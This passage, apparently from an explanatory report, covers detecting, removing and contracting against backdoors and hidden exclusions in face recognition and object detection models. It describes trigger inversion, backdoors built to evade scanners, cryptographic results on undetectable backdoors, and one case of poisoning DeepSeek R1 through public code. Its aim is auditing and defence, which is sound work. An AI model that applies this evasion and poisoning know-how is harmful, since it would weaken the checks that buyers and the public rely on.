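3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch would have to change to push the model towards "speed limit", change it slightly in that direction, and repeat.
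4. Shrink the patch as far as possible while it still works.
5. Do the same for every other label and compare the sizes of the patches.

In a clean model, it should take a fairly large patch to turn every sign into a speed limit sign. If one label needs only a tiny patch, somebody may have planted a shortcut to it. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, write the search as a formula. Let m be a mask that marks where the patch goes, with values from 0 (original picture) to 1 (patch). Then

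altered picture = original × (1 − m) + patch × m

and the scanner looks for the mask and patch that minimise

error in producing the chosen label + λ × size of m

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers a small patch.

An object detector finds many objects in one picture. The scanner has to search over which object to attack, what the model should mistake it for, and where to put the patch, so the number of searches grows quickly. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours per object detector, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by first picking the most likely pairs of categories, then concentrating on the boxes where the patch was starting to work.

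| TrojAI round | Best AUC, weight analysis | Best AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, 2020–21 | Not reported | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Trigger inversion held up better in the harder object detection round, and it can give the auditor a patch to test. If the scanner finds a patch that makes a detector classify a knife as an umbrella, the auditor can print it, stick it on a knife and hold the knife in front of a camera. A supplier would find the result of that test much harder to dismiss than a probability.

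The search works best when the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. It may fail if the trigger resembles ordinary variation in the pictures, or if several triggers lead to the same label. Attackers can also design backdoors to evade it. One TrojAI team built backdoors that give the search less information to guide it, and scanners of this kind missed them. Theorists have designed backdoors that no efficient inspection can find, at least in certain kinds of model.

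### Scanners that pass one test and fail the next

Reese and colleagues tested scanners from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two. Scanners that did well in the December 2020 round mostly did poorly on the February 2021 models, although both rounds tested the same type of model. There was some progress, as one team's February 2021 scanners also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones. But a method developed for pictures needed a lot of extra work to be useful on text.

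Some teams also fitted their scanners too closely to the published examples. In the February 2021 round, several of one team's early versions did very well on the published models but poorly on the withheld ones. A buyer told that a scanner is 95% accurate should therefore ask whether its developers had seen the test models, and whether those models resembled the one being checked.

In an August 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested ODSCAN, which had come top in TrojAI's February 2023 round, on backdoors that affect every object in the picture at once. ODSCAN classified every model as clean. It looks for a patch that turns one particular category into another, but these backdoors made every object vanish, relabelled everything as the same thing, or filled the picture with objects that weren't there.

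Wang and colleagues' own method, DistScan, detects backdoors without looking for a trigger. An object detector first proposes a very large number of boxes, most with low confidence, and then discards nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues found that in a clean model, the categories guessed for these boxes occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. If 60% of the objects in the training pictures were people, about 60% of the guesses should be people. A backdoor disturbs these proportions, so DistScan counts the guesses over a few hundred clean pictures and measures how far their proportions differ from those in the training data.

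The researchers tested DistScan on 288 models, 216 of them tampered with, using two designs (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) and two public image datasets. Its average accuracy was 97.0%. For the backdoor that makes objects vanish, DistScan caught every tampered model in three of the four combinations of design and dataset, and 16 of 18 in the fourth. It wrongly flagged one clean model.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on the same models. On a further 360 models, with other backdoors and designs, the average AUC was 0.87, still well above ODSCAN's 0.58. Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings, and on one design it fell from about 96% to 68% when the researchers used whole pictures instead of cropped objects. They could see which setting worked because they knew which models they had tampered with,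 which an auditor wouldn't know.

DistScan also relies on the supplier to say how many people, vans and knives were in the training pictures. A dishonest supplier could run the tampered model, count its guesses and report those counts instead. The auditor should ask for the records behind the totals.

### Finding one hidden face

None of TrojAI's rounds tested face recognition models. Its methods suit them poorly when the trigger is the hidden man's own face, because there is no patch to reconstruct and the model produces an embedding instead of choosing from a list of labels. In *WIP*, a work in progress from the University of Kansas and Sandia National Laboratories, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) looked for the edit that Zehavi and colleagues invented, which changes only the last layer of a face recognition model so that it stops recognising a chosen person.

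They propose that an auditor compare two photographs of the hidden man twice, once using the numbers from an earlier layer and once using the final embedding, and check whether the results agree. This works because if somebody has altered only the last layer, the earlier layers still recognise him.

To make the results comparable, the researchers took 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people. For each layer, they fitted one bell curve to the distances between same-person pairs and another to the distances between different-person pairs. For any new pair, each layer then gives a score

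r = p(different) ÷ (p(same) + p(different))

where p(same) and p(different) are the heights of the two curves at the distance the layer measured. A score near 0 means that the pair looks like one person, and a score near 1 means that it looks like two. The warning sign is the gap between the scores of the two layers. In an invented example, an earlier layer gives the hidden man's two photographs 0.03 and the final layer gives them 0.97. The gap is 0.94, so the auditor flags the pair.

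The researchers altered 2,000 copies of FaceNet. In 1,000 of them they hid four randomly chosen people, and in the other 1,000 they made the model confuse two people with each other.

| What the edit did | Altered pairs caught when 0.1% of ordinary pairs were wrongly flagged | Altered pairs caught at the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hid four people | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| Made two people match | 95.6% | 88.9% |

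Hidden people were harder to catch because the edit scatters their photographs unpredictably, and some pairs end up close enough together that there is no clear disagreement at the last layer. The exclusion therefore probably had little effect on some of the missed pairs.

This method flags pairs of photographs, so the auditor needs pictures of the hidden person, perhaps from the police's custody database. The 0.1% setting would produce about 1,000 false flags per million pairs. In the tests that made two people match, the strictest setting wrongly flagged 16 pairs per million, few enough for an auditor to check by hand.

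Comparing an earlier layer with the last layer has an advantage over comparing the model's results with those of another company's model. If a record contains the wrong man's photograph, both layers will classify the two pictures as different people, and the auditor can ignore the pair. The check also doesn't need a clean copy of the model.

The check relies on the earlier layers being unaltered, so someone who knows about it could defeat it by altering those too, or by retraining the whole model. The researchers tested it only on FaceNet, and it becomes less reliable as the number of hidden people rises. This last problem is less serious because the edit also works less well on larger numbers. In a model with 57 hidden people, many of their photographs began to match again.

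### Accidental weaknesses that look planted

A model can acquire something very like a backdoor even if nobody plants one. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Someone who discovers one can exploit it as they would a planted backdoor.

Trigger inversion also finds patches that work on clean models, which makes planted triggers harder to identify. ODSCAN reports that such patches often succeed more than half the time in clean object detectors. Its reconstructed versions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time because the reconstruction was imperfect, so the two ranges overlap.

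Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method, is meant to distinguish planted backdoors from natural features. Suppose a model tells Alex from Brian mainly by their noses, and a scanner finds a patch that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray identifies the internal units that distinguish ordinary pictures of the two men, then checks whether the patch acts on the same units. If it does, the patch is probably imitating Brian's nose, and the auditor can treat it as natural. Adding this check made an older scanner 17% to 41% more accurate.

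But "natural" here describes the feature the model uses, and an attacker can choose a natural feature. For example, someone could change the labels on training pictures of people in glasses, without altering the pictures, to create a backdoor triggered by an everyday object.

Even perfect knowledge of the weights wouldn't reveal what anyone intended. For example, an object detector might miss people in orange jackets because nobody labelled them in the training pictures. The labeller may have been careless, the supplier may have told its staff to leave out railway workers and informed the buyer, or a smuggler may have paid for the omission. If the pictures, labels, code and random starting numbers are the same, training produces exactly the same file whether the omission was an ordinary failure, a disclosed exclusion or a hidden one.

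The simplest edit to FaceNet leaves a missing direction that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. If that direction also matches one man's face, somebody has almost certainly edited the model to hide him. The auditor would need emails, access logs and earlier versions of the file to find out who did it and why.

### What a 5% false alarm rate means

A scanner with an AUC of 0.93 catches about 67% of tampered models if it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. With differently distributed scores, a scanner with the same AUC could catch a different share.

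Now suppose that governments scan 2,000 models and that ten of them contain a backdoor. The scanner flags about seven of the ten, along with about 100 of the 1,990 clean models. Only about one flagged model in 16 has a backdoor. The answer depends heavily on how common tampering is:

| Share of models that are tampered with | Chance that a flagged model is tampered with |
|---|---|
| Half, as in TrojAI | 93% |
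| 1 in 10 | 60% |
| 1 in 200 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the real share, but it is surely much lower than half. A buyer who cancelled a contract over one flag would usually be punishing an honest supplier.

A clean scan is also weaker evidence than it seems. If one model in 200 has been tampered with, a model that passes the scan still has about a one in 570 chance of having been tampered with.

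When a scan flags a model, it makes sense to follow up with a different kind of test. The auditor could screen many models with weight analysis, which takes little compute, and then run trigger inversion on the ones it flags, as some of the TrojAI researchers suggest. The auditor could then try any reconstructed trigger in front of a real camera. Running two similar scanners adds less, since both may react to the same natural weakness.

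### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI expanded in 2022 to include removal, since throwing away an expensive model is wasteful if someone can repair it. The programme scored repairs by multiplying two fractions:

fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of ordinary accuracy kept

A repair that stops 93% of a backdoor's successes and keeps 98% of the accuracy scores 0.91.

In one test on image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights left the backdoor working 24% of the time. The same treatment reduced accuracy to 51% in models that had never contained a backdoor, so it is a poor precaution when none has been found. A more complex method, which corrects the model's internal activity as it runs, reduced the backdoor's success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or better. However, its developers trained it on 288 sign-reading models, half of them tampered with, a collection few buyers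 could assemble.

Whether a 7% success rate is enough depends on what the backdoor is for. Such a trigger is useless for hiding from a video camera, which takes many pictures. But an impostor at an automatic gate may need to succeed only once, and ten independent attempts would give him about a 52% chance of getting through.

Arazzi and Nocera combine detection with repair. They freeze the model, attach a small set of extra weights, and train these towards each label in turn. A label with a planted shortcut should need only a small adjustment, because the model is already biased towards it. They do this once with real pictures and once with pictures generated from the model itself. Among 89 tampered classifiers, the two versions identified the same label 70% of the time, and that label was correct in 98% of those cases. When they disagreed, the method kept about two candidates, which included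 the correct label only 63% of the time. The method then reconstructs the trigger and trains the extra weights to ignore it, or leaves the model unchanged if the evidence is too weak.

In those 89 models, the researchers had poisoned 20% of the training pictures. Reese and colleagues mention attacks that succeeded after poisoning 0.005%, which may leave a much fainter trace.

A buyer can't show that any of these repairs is complete. NIST could measure what was left because the testers had planted the triggers and kept pictures containing them. A buyer can check only the triggers that somebody has found, and a model may have others. For a system that looks for dangerous people, a new model from a source the buyer has better reason to trust is usually safer than a repaired one. The buyer should also keep an untouched copy of the old file, because a repair destroys evidence.

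### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs | Computing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | All the weights | Similar models, some clean and some tampered, often 100 or more | Minutes to hours for a batch, plus the cost of making the examples | A research team to build the scanner, much less to run it |
| Trigger inversion | All the weights | Some clean pictures | A few minutes to 50 hours per model | A backdoor specialist to tune the search and judge what it finds |
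| Comparing layers (Khan and colleagues) | Output of two layers | 128 pairs of faces, and photographs of anyone who may be hidden | One extra comparison per pair | An engineer who knows the model's structure |
| Counting early guesses (Wang and colleagues) | Boxes before the model discards any | A few hundred clean pictures and the training totals for each category | One pass through the pictures | An engineer, with care over the settings |
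| Adding extra weights (Arazzi and Nocera) | The weights, and permission to train additions | A small set of clean, labelled pictures | A short training run for each label | A machine learning engineer |

An auditor can't use any of these methods with only the finished product, which takes in a picture and returns a name or a box. They also can't be used on the compiled libraries that companies submit to NIST's face recognition tests, unless the supplier adds a way to read the internal layers. A supplier worried about its trade secrets could let the auditor work at the supplier's premises, but the auditor would then have to confirm that the file there is the same one the police are running.

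## Can anyone prove that a model has no hidden exclusion?

No current method can prove that a face recognition model trained by someone else has no hidden exclusion. Tests cover only the people and conditions the tester tried, and inspection finds only the kinds of tampering that inspectors know how to look for. Better tests and scanners would help, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape them all.

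### What the cryptographers proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own records and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and for a fee it tells applicants which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get approved. A dishonest face recognition supplier could similarly sell slightly altered passport photographs to wanted men.

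Their broader theorem applies to any model, but only when the auditor is limited to black-box tests. A supplier can add a backdoor such that nobody without its secret key can feasibly find even one input for which the altered model and the original give different outputs. The two models therefore get the same score on any test the auditor can devise. Seeing a few inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the auditor produce another one.

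This theorem assumes that some calculations are easy to do but too hard to reverse in practice. Nobody has proved this assumption, but digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine, also depend on it. If it were false, much of the internet's security would fail too.

The narrower theorem covers auditors who see everything, including the weights, the training data and the supplier's random numbers. For two simple kinds of network, a supplier can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor that no efficient program can detect, by tampering only with the random numbers. This theorem needs more specific assumptions. For one kind of network, it assumes that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard, as does much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that a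 faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem is evidence that any real supplier has done this. The narrower theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer, while face recognition models have many, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

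An auditor who can see the weights may still catch the backdoor in the broader theorem, because the altered network has an extra part that checks for the secret key. The researchers did not try to disguise that part, although they thought a supplier might sometimes be able to hide it.

These backdoors also respond to small, exact changes in a digital input, which someone can make to a passport photograph he uploads but not to a police camera's image of him walking past. If the trigger is simply a man's face, the theorems don't guarantee that the supplier's backdoor will stay hidden. Anyone who tests the model with two ordinary photographs of him will see it fail, although it's hard to know whom to test.

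Retraining a model does not reliably remove a hidden exclusion. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that the standard method of retraining leaves every weight unchanged. A buyer who tried to adapt such a network to local cameras would notice that retraining had no effect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

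They illustrate the idea with a program that gets 15% of sums wrong. Suppose someone wants to add 4,120 and 377 but suspects that the program has been sabotaged to get that sum wrong. He picks a random number, say 150, and asks the program for 4,120 + 150 and 377 − 150. He then asks it to add the two answers, 4,270 and 227, which gives 4,497. He never asks for 4,120 + 377 itself, so sabotaging that sum has no effect. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If he repeats this with many random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be correct.

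The researchers proved that similar methods, which need only black-box access, remove backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a short series of yes-or-no questions. But nobody knows of such a pattern linking photographs to identities, and a buyer can't split a picture of one man into random pictures of other people and add up the results. The researchers call their evidence for real-world models preliminary.

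Another approach is to add random noise to each picture several times and average the model's answers. This disables a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives. This method wouldn't help against a model that ignores one man's face, because the noise doesn't remove his face from the picture.

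A cruder method does work on faces. A police force can run two suppliers' models side by side and raise an alert if either finds a match. The second model would still recognise a man hidden from the first, unless both suppliers excluded him or built their models on the same tampered public model. The force would have to pay for two products and handle false alerts from both.

### Checking how the supplier made the model

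A buyer can also examine how the supplier produced the model.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the buyer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | Which pictures and labels the supplier says it used, and where they came from | That the records are complete and the labels honest |
| An observer during training | That the supplier ran the stated program | The data, the random numbers and the computers |
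| Repeated training by an outsider | That the stated data and program produce this file | The data and the random numbers |
| A signed version | Who released the file, and that nobody has changed it since | The signer, and everyone with access to the signing key |
| A fingerprint | That two files are identical | The device that calculates the fingerprint |

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend auditable records of training data and tamper-proof logs for the most advanced general-purpose models. They consider these defences badly underdeveloped. Records matter even when the supplier is honest, because outsiders can plant material in its training data. They describe a security researcher who created a backdoor in the language model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories, without any access to the company. A supplier that collects faces from the web faces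 a similar risk, so its records should show where each picture came from.

A supplier may want to keep its dataset secret. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a language model was trained on an approved dataset without revealing the contents. Generating the proof took less than a second for one dataset, but someone still has to decide whether to approve the dataset.

Repeated training is the strongest of these checks. Suppose a supplier trains a model honestly and then edits the last layer to hide one man, as Zehavi and colleagues did with FaceNet. An outsider who repeats the training will get a file that differs from the supplier's. The check works only if both runs do the arithmetic identically, and graphics processors often don't unless engineers take special care.

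Repeating only parts of the training takes less computation. The supplier saves copies of the model during training, and the auditor repeats a few of the stretches between them. If the auditor picks 20 of 1,000 stretches at random, a change made in one stretch has only a 2% chance of being found. The auditor should always repeat the last stretch and compare the result with the delivered file, because this comparison would reveal an edit to the finished weights.

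Repeating the training can't reveal poisoned data, because the same poisoned pictures produce the same backdoor both times. It can also miss tampering with the random numbers used in training. To prevent that, the auditor can supply the numbers, or the two sides can each seal a number in an envelope, then open both and add the numbers. The sum is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

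A more serious limitation, which Goldwasser and colleagues point out, is that these checks suit a customer who specifies the training and pays somebody else to run it. Police forces buy face recognition because the supplier has expertise and data that they lack, so they have no training specification of their own to check the supplier's work against.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A fingerprint is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same string. A laboratory can publish the fingerprint of the model it tested, and a police force can compare it with the fingerprint of its own copy.

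The laboratory should fingerprint the exact model file that the force will run, because converting a model to another format changes the file. It should also fingerprint the surrounding code and settings. A match shows only that the files are the same. A model with a backdoor also has a valid fingerprint, and its supplier can sign it.

If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the buyer never sees the model file. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the alternatives to inspecting it. Secure hardware can report, with little delay, which program it is running, but the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several companies can also run the same model and compare answers, which works if at least one of them is honest.

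A supplier can also commit to its weights in advance and reveal a small random sample of the model's internal calculations each time it runs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to the calculations of a large language model took about 6 milliseconds, while producing a full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are still working on security against a supplier who invents the internal calculations. The method is therefore better suited to catching a company that substitutes a cheaper model than one that is determined to exclude someone from recognition.

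### Proving a score without revealing the model

A full cryptographic proof can be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to check test scores. For a face recognition model, the procedure would be roughly this:

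1. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of its secret weights.
2. The buyer chooses the test pictures.
3. The supplier runs the model on each picture and produces a proof that weights with this fingerprint gave this answer.
4. The buyer checks the proofs and calculates the score.
5. Later, the buyer can pick any result from live use and demand a proof that the same weights produced it.

The weights stay secret, but the buyer generally learns the network's design. The supplier can't lie about the model's answers, and it can't switch to other weights without failing a later challenge.

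The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), each proof took 15 seconds for a small network that detects faked images. In *ZKTorch* (2025), Chen, Tang and Kang tested much larger networks on a server with 4 terabytes of memory.

| Model | Number of weights | Time to prove one picture | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (South and colleagues) | 19,800 | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
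| ResNet-50, an image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 25.6 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 minute |
| RetinaNet, an object detector (Chen and colleagues) | 34 million | 14 hours 44 minutes | 20 minutes |

At the ResNet-50 speed, one server would need about two years to prove the results for 10,000 pictures. A hundred servers could do it in about a week, which might be affordable for an important contract.

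Chen and colleagues built a general system, but systems designed for one type of network can be faster. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits each proof into parts that a computer can work on simultaneously. It produced proofs for three image networks up to 3.25 times faster than an earlier specialised system. Xia and colleagues still described proof generation as the bottleneck in November 2026.

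Proving every result from a live camera is impractical. The cameras in Southend captured 39,401 faces in one day, and at the ResNet-50 speed, the proofs would take one server nearly eight years. The buyer could instead challenge 300 results at random. If the supplier had used a different model for 1% of faces, these challenges would detect it about 95% of the time. But if the supplier switched models for only one man who walked past once, the chance of detecting it would be less than 1%. The buyer also needs the original picture to make a challenge, and police systems delete the images of people who don't match.

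These proof systems work with whole numbers, so the supplier proves results for a rounded copy of the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rounding reduced ResNet-50's accuracy only from 76.5% to 76.0%. But unless the cameras also run the rounded copy, the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one in use.

### Why a proved score covers only the pictures tested

A supplier who sees the test pictures in advance can train a model to do well on them and badly on everything else. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that scored over 99% on the auditor's data but under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The proofs were valid because the models did get those scores on the auditor's data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simpler kind of model, but early results suggest that neural networks have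 the same weakness. Six of nine published methods for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable.

The remedy is for the supplier to commit to the model by publishing its fingerprint before the auditor draws a fresh random sample of test pictures. The supplier then can't tailor the model to the test. The auditor needs new pictures for the next version, because the supplier will have seen the old ones.

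A "proof of training" may show only that a model achieves a certain score. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the supplier of a language model proves that its committed weights achieve a stated result on a chosen set of texts, but the auditor doesn't learn what data or training produced those weights.

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) describe a method for proving that a model gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of one chosen input. For a photograph, this covers every way of making each pixel very slightly lighter or darker. They proved this in five minutes for networks with up to 2.9 million weights, about a ninth as many as ResNet-50.

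Such a proof could rule out a backdoor that depends on invisible changes to that one photograph. It wouldn't cover another photograph of the same man, such as one of him in a hat. The 2022 theorems also imply that, for the simple networks where backdoors are undetectable, no efficient method can certify the clean models without also certifying some that contain backdoors.

### A claim the buyer can support, and one it can't

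Suppose a police force wants to know how often a new version of its software misses people. A million people in its custody database have at least two photographs each. After the supplier commits to the new version, the force picks 10,000 of these people at random. It searches for each person with one photograph while another is in the database. The software misses 300 people, or 3%.

Luck and colleagues use a standard formula for how far a random sample can mislead. For n independent cases, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most

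2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, this is 2e^(−8), or about 0.07%. The force can therefore make this claim with more than 99.9% confidence:

> The version with this fingerprint, at this match threshold and with this database, misses at most 5% of people who have two custody photographs, when the search picture is one of those photographs.

The formula is conservative because it holds for any true rate. A calculation specific to a 3% rate would lower the limit to about 3.6%. If the force runs the software itself, it can count the misses directly and doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. The claim doesn't cover blurred CCTV pictures, people with only one photograph or the next version of the software.

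The force could not use the same test to claim that the software has no exclusions. The test supports only the claim that the software misses no more than five per cent of people. Five per cent of a million people is 50,000, so that claim would still be true if the supplier had deliberately hidden 50 people.

To show that a model has no exclusions, the force would have to test everyone who might walk past a camera, including people it has no photographs of, and every hat, pattern or pixel change that could act as a trigger. The number of possible 112 by 112 pixel colour pictures has about 90,600 digits, so nobody can test them all. Choosing the pictures more carefully wouldn't be enough either, because a supplier can plant a backdoor that no feasible search will find.

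## What must buyers check, and what can they write into a contract?

British police can't just take a supplier's word that its face recognition software treats people fairly. A court established this in a case brought by Edward Bridges, who complained that South Wales Police had used live face recognition (NEC's NeoFace Watch) on him twice, in a Cardiff street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018.

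### What the Bridges judgment requires

Under the Equality Act 2010, a public authority must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. A lower court ruled against Bridges on this point because nobody had firm evidence that NeoFace was biased. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). The judges held that the duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information it should consider. An authority that lacks the information must take reasonable steps to get it, and can't delegate the duty.

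NEC refused to release details of its training data, which it called commercially sensitive. It offered only general assurances, for example that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women. The judges thought the secrecy might be understandable, but ruled that "it does not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty".

The force also relied on an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. The judges found this inadequate because he didn't know the race or sex of the people who had passed the cameras without causing an alert. They accepted that the force couldn't know this, since the system deletes those people's data, but concluded that the software therefore needed testing. They also found that it wasn't enough that an officer checks every match, or that the system was only on trial.

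*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) asks whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. The judgment places that duty on the government. It doesn't require a supplier to open its files, because a police force can also satisfy itself through independent testing. The National Physical Laboratory later tested NeoFace for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police.

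The duty covers only how an authority reaches a decision, so a force that tests its software and finds a difference between groups can still use the software if it has considered the difference seriously. Bridges won only a declaration that the force had broken the law. The judges said only that they hoped other forces would check their own software, and four years later Essex Police were still relying on their supplier's figures.

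The duty also covers only discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. A supplier that makes its model ignore one gangster hasn't discriminated on any such ground, so a police force could comply with the judgment without looking for hidden exclusions.

### How the Home Office chose IDEMIA

The Home Office tested software before buying it for a new national service that will help police identify suspects from photographs and video stills. It says it held an open competition and judged bidders partly on how their algorithms performed in its own test environment. A supplier risks much less by refusing a test after the contract is signed than during bidding, when refusing loses it the sale.

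IDEMIA won, and the Home Office then commissioned an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same 401 volunteers and roughly 180,000 custody photographs as the Cognitec test. With no threshold set, IDEMIA's software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Its scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's.

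| Match threshold | Searches that missed the right person | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,010 | 0% | 5% |
| 2,343 | 0% | 1% |
| 3,052 to 3,981 | 0% | 0% |
| 6,040 | 1% | 0% |
| 7,727 | 5% | 0% |

At match thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, the software made no mistakes, so its error rates did not differ between groups. The one exception was a pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored about as highly against each other as pictures of the same person usually do. The laboratory left those comparisons out of the false positive rate. Cognitec's software had no range of thresholds without mistakes.

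Outside this range, error rates differed between groups. At 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of searches for Black women, 4.7% for Black men and 1.7% for Asian men. At 2,010, it wrongly matched 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences in false positives between ethnic groups were not statistically significant.

These results don't guarantee that a threshold of 3,500 will work equally well for the police. If the new service searches as many photographs as the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million, each search will have about 100 times as many chances of a false match as in the test. In the laboratory's figures, false positives halve each time the threshold rises by roughly 145 points. If that continued, a threshold of 3,500 would give a false match in very roughly one search in 250, which seems manageable.

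Misses are the bigger worry. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, but the test pictures were sharp. A blurred doorbell picture will score lower, and some correct matches could fall below 3,500. The results at 7,727 suggest that Black women would be among the first affected. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for picture quality, so the Home Office should repeat the test with the kind of pictures detectives submit.

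### A model that changes after the sale

New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs leads a contract that lets government agencies buy face recognition as a service. According to New Zealand Government Procurement's *Facial recognition as-a-service*, the supplier manages software upgrades and the agencies manage only how much they use. The contract lasts ten years and can be renewed twice, for three years each time.

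In the Bridges case, an NEC manager gave evidence that the company typically releases a new version of its algorithm every year. A supplier that did the same in New Zealand could replace the model about 15 times in 16 years, so a test at the start of the contract would reveal little about the model in use at the end. The public description of the contract doesn't mention retesting, though the detailed terms, which are confidential, may well require it.

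Automatic upgrades might have kept British police from using an outdated version of Cognitec's software. Buyers should be able to get improvements quickly, but they also need to know when the model changes and have a chance to test the new version first.

### What US auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases by four agencies, including face comparison software for airport security. Most of the contracts GAO reviewed were for services.

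Officials at all the agencies struggled to define their requirements and to test what they bought. Maven looks for possible military targets in aerial and satellite images. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, and officials then found they couldn't hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries. The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to buy planning software more quickly, but its terms didn't let the agency require testing after the purchase.

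FEMA also bought a model that assesses storm damage from aerial pictures. Officials noticed that it struggled to tell different types of homes apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions that weren't in its training pictures. They told the supplier but didn't record this for colleagues elsewhere in the agency. FEMA has since retired the system.

None of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases, but all agreed to start. GAO had also reported in 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security could do more to address the risk of bias in the surveillance technology its officers use in public.

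### What the White House requires

The main federal rules on buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025). They still appear to be in force, since GAO treated them as current in April 2026, as did the OECD in a July catalogue entry, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026).

Agencies must test products before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must let agencies keep monitoring the system afterwards, and suppliers must give them the access and time they need for independent tests. These tests must use the agency's own data, which should resemble the data in real use and be inaccessible to the supplier. Essex Police would have benefited from these rules.

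The rules on updates are weaker. The memorandum only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. It asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features, but a supplier could replace a model's weights without adding a feature.

A companion memorandum on how agencies use AI counts biometric identification among "high-impact" uses, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. These uses require testing before deployment, a written impact assessment and continuous monitoring. Agencies can waive some of these controls but must disclose any waiver.

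The purchasing memorandum doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems, where someone might have the strongest motive to hide a person. It also doesn't bind the local police forces that buy much of the country's surveillance software.

A newer set of rules leaves out recognition models. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft applied to contracts for AI of any kind. After industry objected, GSA narrowed it to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026.

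*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run its own tests of a language model and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased or less accurate. An agency that buys face recognition has to negotiate similar terms itself.

### Six terms worth demanding

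Contracts already affect whom a system can find. A South Wales Police document quoted in the Bridges judgment says the force's contract limited watchlists to 2,000 images. It also normally left children off its watchlists because the software was less accurate on young faces. The force knew about both limits, and a good contract would ensure it knew about every other limit too.

**Disclosure of every exclusion.** This term deals with filters, settings and edits that the supplier hasn't mentioned. It could read:

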